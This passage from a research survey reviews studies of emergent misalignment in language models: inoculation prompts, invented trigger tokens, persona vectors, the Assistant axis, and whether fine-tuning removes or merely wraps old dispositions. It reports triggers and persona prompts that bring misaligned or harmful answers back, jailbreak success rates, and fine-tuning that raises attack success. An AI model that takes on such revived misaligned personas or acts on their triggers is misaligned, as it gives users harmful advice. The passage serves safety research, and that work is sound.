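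Kwon and colleagues inoculated two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, against five datasets of bad advice. In the smaller model, misaligned answers averaged 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. For each test prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations over the inoculated training examples. They compared this with the similarity of the prompts' text, as judged by a separate model. A second experiment inoculated the models against writing in capitals.

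| Behavior and model | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

For writing in capitals, text similarity ranked the prompts slightly worse than chance. An instruction not to use capitals is worded much like an instruction to use them, while a request for an announcement is worded differently but may still suggest capitals.

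The misalignment result is harder to interpret because the test prompts included direct requests for bad advice. Such requests would make many models misbehave, and they probably also produce activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. A correlation calculated only over harmless prompts would be better evidence about unexpected triggers. Kwon and colleagues also note that they did not change the activations to test whether this changed the behavior.

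Some of the spread of misalignment is predictable before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the original models on the prompts they would later be fine-tuned on and on 822 other user requests. The closer a request was to the center of the training prompts in the original model's activations, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training without inoculation. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. The calculation used averages over groups of up to 20 requests and the best layer for each model, so predictions for a single request would be less accurate.

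On this view, the cue f in this section's opening equation is a matter of degree, and it is low for questions far from the training data. The format of the data affects that distance. When Li, Dai and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of as requests for advice, misaligned answers to the usual chat questions fell by an average of 52.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the questions were too far from the code, so a low rate of misaligned answers to chat questions doesn't show that a dataset is harmless.

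### Trying to make the trigger narrower

Inoculation prompts normally use ordinary words, which can also appear in other prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried an invented token instead. A new token means nothing to a model, so they first gave it a meaning in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it.

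After the model's ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the new token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token. The last three rows below use a system prompt that puts the assistant in a mode with an ordinary English name.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining on the token, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
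| Midtraining on the token, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtraining, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Midtraining, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Midtraining, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

The invented token reduced misalignment, but the English word "quarantine" cancelled nearly all the benefit. None of these prompts had raised misalignment before training on the risky advice. The model might have responded to the meaning of the words or to the phrase about a mode, which also appeared in training. A prompt that used the same phrase with an unrelated word would help show which.

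The method was also unreliable. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a separate series of runs, increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. Ordinary inoculation prompts, in 64 different wordings, prevented risky advice better than this method did and prevented broader misalignment about equally well.

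Results with reinforcement learning were more mixed. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded only dangerous advice, midtraining on a mix of unsafe behaviors kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When they also rewarded models for following detailed formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. In the midtrained models, adding such instructions to a test question now made misaligned answers more likely, because the instructions had become an unintended second cue.

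#### Removing part of the weights

Riché and colleagues use a low-rank adapter instead of a prompt. They train it on the unwanted behavior alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the actual task. At deployment they discard the first adapter and keep the second. No text marks the bad examples, so the model has less opportunity to learn a textual trigger.

The simplest version of this method created no harmless-looking triggers in the three setups where inoculation prompting did. An automated search for harmful conversations also found no new weakness. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the first adapter must have learned the unwanted behavior. The method also works on behavior a prompt can't elicit, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. But it suppressed more of the behavior the developer wanted to keep, and versions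 that kept more of it brought back some triggers.

#### Showing good behavior in other contexts

Another remedy is to include some training examples without the inoculation prompt. In ordinary inoculation, every example carries the same prompt, so the model never sees what to do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted behavior, with varied prompts, including denials of the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the model sees them repeatedly, so they make up 25% of the training.

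In the equation, the clean examples lower b under many different prompts, so an accidental cue is less likely to bring out the unwanted behavior. The method reduced unwanted behavior under unrelated prompts in all six setups that Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested, and on average it kept more of the wanted behavior than ordinary inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less. Bad examples mistakenly included among the clean ones brought the unwanted behavior back under ordinary prompts, but clean examples mistakenly placed under the inoculation prompt did little damage.

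An inoculated model still misbehaves when prompted to. A developer can weaken that response by changing how the model is trained to answer under the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that trains an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when given the inoculation prompt. Related triggers might still work, since consistency training against other cues carried over only partly to new ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behavior under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but a substantial amount remained.

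## Where in the model dispositions reside

An inoculated model still misbehaves when someone restores the prompt used in its training. Researchers explain this with three broad views of what the weights contain while the model is behaving well.

On the repertoire view, pretraining gives a model many characters, and post-training changes only which of them appears by default. This assumes that post-training is too short and narrow to build or destroy a character. If so, any prompt that strongly implies a character should bring it out, whether or not the prompt resembles the post-training data.

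On the conditional-rule view, training links a new behavior to whatever features the training prompts had in common. Those features should then trigger the behavior even if their meaning is unrelated to it, while a prompt that describes the behavior but lacks those features may fail to trigger it.

On the rewriting view, enough training changes the mechanisms that produce the behavior. After that, no prompt should elicit the behavior more easily than it would in a model that never had it, and retraining the behavior should take as long as teaching it to such a model.

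Each view may be right about some dispositions. For example, the random tokens that trigger refusals in BackdoorAlign imply no character, so they fit the conditional-rule view best. The harmless coding template that brought back misaligned behavior in GPT-4o also fits that view best.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of the repertoire view. It compares a pretrained model to an author who has to understand many characters to continue their stories. Post-training picks out and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to.

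The formal statement of *the persona selection model* is Bayesian. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example, a prompt x with a response y, raises the probability of personas that would answer x with y and lowers the probability of personas that would not. At deployment, the context shifts the distribution again. In symbols,

P(persona | training, context) ∝ P(persona) · P(training examples | persona) · P(context | persona).

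This goes further than saying that training sets the prior. It treats training examples and demonstrations in a prompt as the same kind of evidence, so enough of one can offset the other. On this account, many-shot jailbreaking works because the prompt contains overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request.

The account also explains why narrow training has broad effects. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than other people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious assistant more probable. Marks and colleagues also describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. They compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

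Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior this explains, and some of their results don't fit its strictest form. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered two tasks, one of the model's favorites and a harmful one, and left the choice to a coin flip. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the favorite task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version gave the two results roughly even odds. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin flip in the user's text, outside the assistant's turn.

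Marks and colleagues report that most of a model's internal features carry over from pretraining, but that a small share, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training. Many of these concern refusal and other behavior typical of assistants. Even a small share could matter, because refusing harmful requests is one of the main dispositions that safety training is meant to add.

Selection and conditional rules can also work together. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, both characters would come from pretraining, but the rule for switching between them would be new.

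### Persona directions before and after post-training

If post-training selects from a repertoire of characters, a model should already represent those characters before post-training. Researchers look for these representations with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and found that prompts and fine-tuning shift a model's traits through the same vectors.

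In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how fine-tuning can have the same effect as steering a model with a persona vector v. A low-rank adapter can learn to add the same vector b to the activations on every prompt. If b = αv, the training is equivalent to steering with strength α.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona vectors in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue short texts about a character with a trait and about a character with the opposite trait, and extracted a vector from the continuations. They steered the model with this vector, and a judge scored how strongly the output showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

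Usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humor had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, so post-training had kept the directions. It weakened their effect mostly during DPO, while supervised fine-tuning weakened it only for rudeness.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, far from 1 but well above the near-zero similarity expected of random directions in a space that large. Steering effects were also modest. In a comparison of ways to extract the evil vector, steering raised the evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points, from a starting score below 2. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens barely affected the chat version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude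 that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength, but the Apertus result is an exception.

Research on emotions provides similar evidence. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. In all six versions, the classifiers distinguished emotional passages from neutral ones almost perfectly, even though the passages contained no emotion words. However, a model can recognize an emotion without being disposed to express it.

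#### A map of the repertoire

*The Assistant Axis* maps whole characters instead of single traits. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged each role's activations. These averages varied most along a direction with roles such as ghost and bard at one end and professional roles such as consultant and evaluator at the other. The default assistant was near the professional end. The Assistant axis is the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average over all the roles.

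Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. In ordinary chats, the role dimensions accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

Gemma's base version had almost the same role dimensions as its chat version, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the base model was reading text that the chat model had written. Steering gives better evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models described supportive occupations, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often.

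Context moves a chat model along the axis easily. A model's position in each reply depended mainly on the latest user message. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, while the same requests without a persona succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues then set a minimum τ for the activations' component along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

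If an activation h has a component along this axis below τ, the formula raises that component to τ. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. But about 40% of the harmful answers remained, so a model can also give them while staying close to the assistant along this axis.

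### Wrappers around old abilities

A representation can survive post-training even if the behavior that once used it has changed. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied the behavior itself in small transformers trained on artificial strings. In pretraining, the models learned to count particular letters, mostly "a". Fine-tuning then taught them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared once more than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

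If pretraining had included few examples of counting b, the models learned something like this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved the count of a and worsened the count of b. Classifiers could also still recover the number of a's from the middle layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must be careful about what they infer from the mere presence of information in a network. The deletions are stronger evidence because they changed what the model did.

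Fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a thin wrapper. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the old count harder for classifiers to recover from the models that used the shortcut. In a related test without the shortcut, the higher rate also changed which letters the model attended to. These results favor the rewriting view, at least for small models and strong enough training.

#### Relearning to write plot twists

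Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. The models learned to include plot twists during pretraining and to leave them out during fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the models to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two suppressed models that started at the same rate.

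| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster, which suggests that suppression had left part of the ability in place. The percentages are uncertain because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. In that case, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

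The control is also a small example of data filtering, in which a developer removes unwanted material before pretraining. Filtering made the model slower to learn twists later but did not prevent it from learning them.

#### Changing the form of the request

Conjugate prompting is a way to look for hidden abilities without retraining the model. Kotha and colleagues (2023) changed the form of a prompt but not the ability it required, and recovered abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have erased. For instance, a tester might translate a request into a language that the fine-tuning data didn't include.

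If this method brings a disposition back, the result fits both the repertoire view and the conditional-rule view, since a wrapper that responds to the form of a request may not activate when the form changes. Failure to bring it back is some evidence that the disposition was removed. For example, the rude persona that PACE had erased from Llama did not return in four other languages.

### Values introduced during pretraining

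If late training tends to add wrappers, introducing values earlier might make them more durable. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the training documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written constitution and cited its relevant articles.

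One model learned from these comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining, at the end. The researchers matched the text the two models learned to predict and gave both models the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, the early model did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices. It also led by 14 points on hard questions about the constitution. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, these leads were about 4 and 7 points.

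Early training did not help with jailbreaks, which the midtrained model resisted as well or better. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised attack success on one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20 and 60%, depending on the model. Excluding harmful documents from pretraining did not prevent this increase, but mixing in 3,000 safety examples did. The chemistry training also weakened the models' values, but the early models kept their lead, as they did when the researchers removed the direction in the activations that controls refusal.

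These results count against the idea that post-training can give a model any character a developer wants, because increasing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60% had little effect on how the model responded to the dilemmas. But they also support part of the repertoire view. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the voice of the pretraining comments, so post-training still had to select the character that pretraining had supplied.

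Some of the difference may come from the learning rate rather than the timing. Midtraining took place in the cooldown stage, when developers usually lower the learning rate, and Jain and colleagues found that low rates leave more of the old behavior intact. A comparison at a constant learning rate would separate the two effects. Minder and colleagues measured values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they answered freely.

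### When a prompt brings a behavior back

Much of the evidence for the repertoire view depends on the inference that if a prompt or a little training brings out a behavior, the model must already have had it. Beckmann and Butlin reason this way about emergent misalignment. They find it implausible that training on insecure code could create harmful medical advice, extreme politics and a wish to have Hitler to dinner, so they conclude that the weights already contained the paths to those answers.

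The inference is too quick, because a prompt can create a tendency that the model then acts on with abilities from its weights. Frontier models treated a minus sign as a plus after seeing two examples, though pretraining had hardly given them a disposition to do so. They inferred the rule from the examples and applied it using their general ability at arithmetic. Similarly, a model that knows what medicines do and what it means to harm someone could write dangerous advice when prompted, without ever having had a tendency to give it.

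When a prompt elicits a behavior, the result is weaker evidence about the weights the more information the prompt contains about that behavior. Harmless triggers, such as the coding template, are therefore better evidence than a system prompt that asks for rudeness.

#### An experiment that separates the two explanations

A decisive test needs a control model and a detail that a model couldn't guess. An experiment on rudeness could work like this:

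1. Make two copies of a polite model. Train one to be rude and to end each insult with a phrase drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Leave the other alone.
2. Give both copies the same politeness training until they are rude equally rarely.
3. Try to bring back the rudeness in both, using prompts and small amounts of retraining that never include the phrase.

Either copy could become rude again through general ability, but it would then produce the right phrase only by luck, at most about once in 1,000 rude answers. If the first copy used the phrase in 5% of its rude answers, 50 times that rate, the politeness training must have left part of the earlier training in place. If both copies became rude equally easily and neither used the phrase, there would be no sign that anything specific from the earlier training had survived.

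A model could forget the phrase but keep the tendency, so the speed of relearning is a useful second measure. This can be expressed as the difference in log-odds between the suppressed model and the control after the same amount of retraining. For the plot twists, the difference after 30 steps was about 1.0 nats at the higher learning rate and 0.6 at the lower one. A test by He and colleagues with insecure code used a similar control and found the opposite, with suppressed models becoming misaligned again less readily than the original.

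Minder and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one with the random phrase. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. The early model still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without the pretraining comments never cited them. A model can't work out an article's number in a document it doesn't know, so these citations must have come from pretraining. They show that knowledge of the constitution survived, but not necessarily that a value did.

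For dispositions that come from ordinary pretraining, the control would have to be a second model pretrained without the relevant text. Researchers can afford to pretrain a second small model, but a second frontier model would cost far more. It would also be hard to remove every example of malice from the data without removing much of the historical writing and fiction.

### Weights, context or persona

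A disposition is a probability given a context, so it depends on the weights and the context together. It is also possible to attribute it to the persona, as people do when they say that the assistant is polite and the villain is rude. Beckmann and Butlin examine a related problem, which is what in a language model would count as a mind, if anything does. They defend three candidates:

- The virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
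- The instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active.
- The model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona's behavior in every conversation where it appears.

Suppose a model is polite for ten turns and then becomes persistently rude. If the disposition belongs to the virtual instance, the same instance has changed its character. If it belongs to the instance-persona, a rude character has replaced a polite one. If it belongs to the model-persona, the rude character is the one other users have met, and a developer could try to remove its mechanisms from the weights.

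#### Editing the past without changing the text

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to generate later ones. The researchers shifted only the stored results for the model's own earlier replies, by about 15% along the Assistant axis, and left the text unchanged.

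When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. The persona therefore persisted partly because of the model's earlier activations. But the activations don't hold the disposition independently of the weights and the text, because the same weights would compute nearly the same activations from the same text. The experiment covers only one model and one conversation.

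#### How much the persona explains

Attributing a disposition to a persona is useful if it predicts which behaviors will change together. Emergent misalignment is the best example. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such deep changes from more superficial roles. In work they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model more deeply immersed in the character did not. Models that played historical figures convincingly also kept most of their internal representations of what is true, while emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly.

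An obvious weakness of the model-persona view is that two conversations with the same persona share no memories. The view also requires personas to have boundaries clear enough that someone can recognize the same one in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such personas: the assistant, an evil one and one that claims to be conscious. If other characters have no clear boundaries between them, a persona is only a label for a range of contexts in which the model behaves similarly. If training left a model with a single persona, the persona and the model would have the same dispositions.
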